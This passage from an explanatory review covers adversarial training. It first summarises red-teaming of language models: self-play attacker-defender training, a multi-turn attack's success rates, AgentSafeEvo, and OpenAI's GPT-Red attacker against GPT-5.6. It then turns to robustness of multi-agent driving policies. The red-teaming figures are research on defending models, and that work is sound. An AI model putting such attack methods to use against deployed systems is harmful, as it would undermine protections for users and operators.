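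Self-play gave only weak protection against an unfamiliar method that attacks over several turns of conversation. The method succeeded on 62 to 80 per cent of requests after self-play, compared with 76 to 88 per cent before. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) also trains the attacker and defender together. Its final attacker had a success rate of 92.6 per cent against the original defender and 49.8 per cent against the final one.

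OpenAI used much more computation and got better results. In scenarios withheld from training, its trained attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in under 4 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.6, a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could revise an attack after seeing its result, but it had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained further against GPT-5.6 might do better, and Wallace and colleagues themselves call robustness "far from solved".

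### From deliberate attacks to accidents

An opponent looks for the worst case, so its success rate, like the number of failures found by a search, is a poor guide to how often a weakness would cause accidents. That depends on how often dangerous situations arise. If a refined platoon crashes from only one starting state in a million, an opponent that can choose the starting state could still cause a crash every time.

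A policy's resistance to an opponent can be evidence that it is safe from accidents, but only within the opponent's limits. If no change to the sensor readings below a certain size can cause a collision, then random errors below that size cannot cause one either. A trained opponent's failure to cause a collision does not prove that no such change exists, because the opponent may have missed an attack that works. It also does not show whether the policy is safe from accidents with other causes, such as a wet road or a larger sensor fault.

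The opponent's limits also affect how much retraining harms performance. An opponent that could place a stationary car in front of a fast platoon would cause crashes that no policy can avoid, and training on them might only make the cars slower. Müller and colleagues reduced this problem in their ship experiment by requiring the other vessel to obey the rules. For a platoon, the opponent could control the lead car within normal braking limits, which would represent a careless driver better than an unrestricted attacker would.

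In Zhu and colleagues' tests, random noise raised the safety cost about as much as the deliberate attack for MACPO and HASAC-Lag, but it had almost no effect on WCMASAC and none on MAPPO-Lagrangian. For the last two teams, the attack therefore exposed a weakness that random sensor errors of the same size would rarely trigger.
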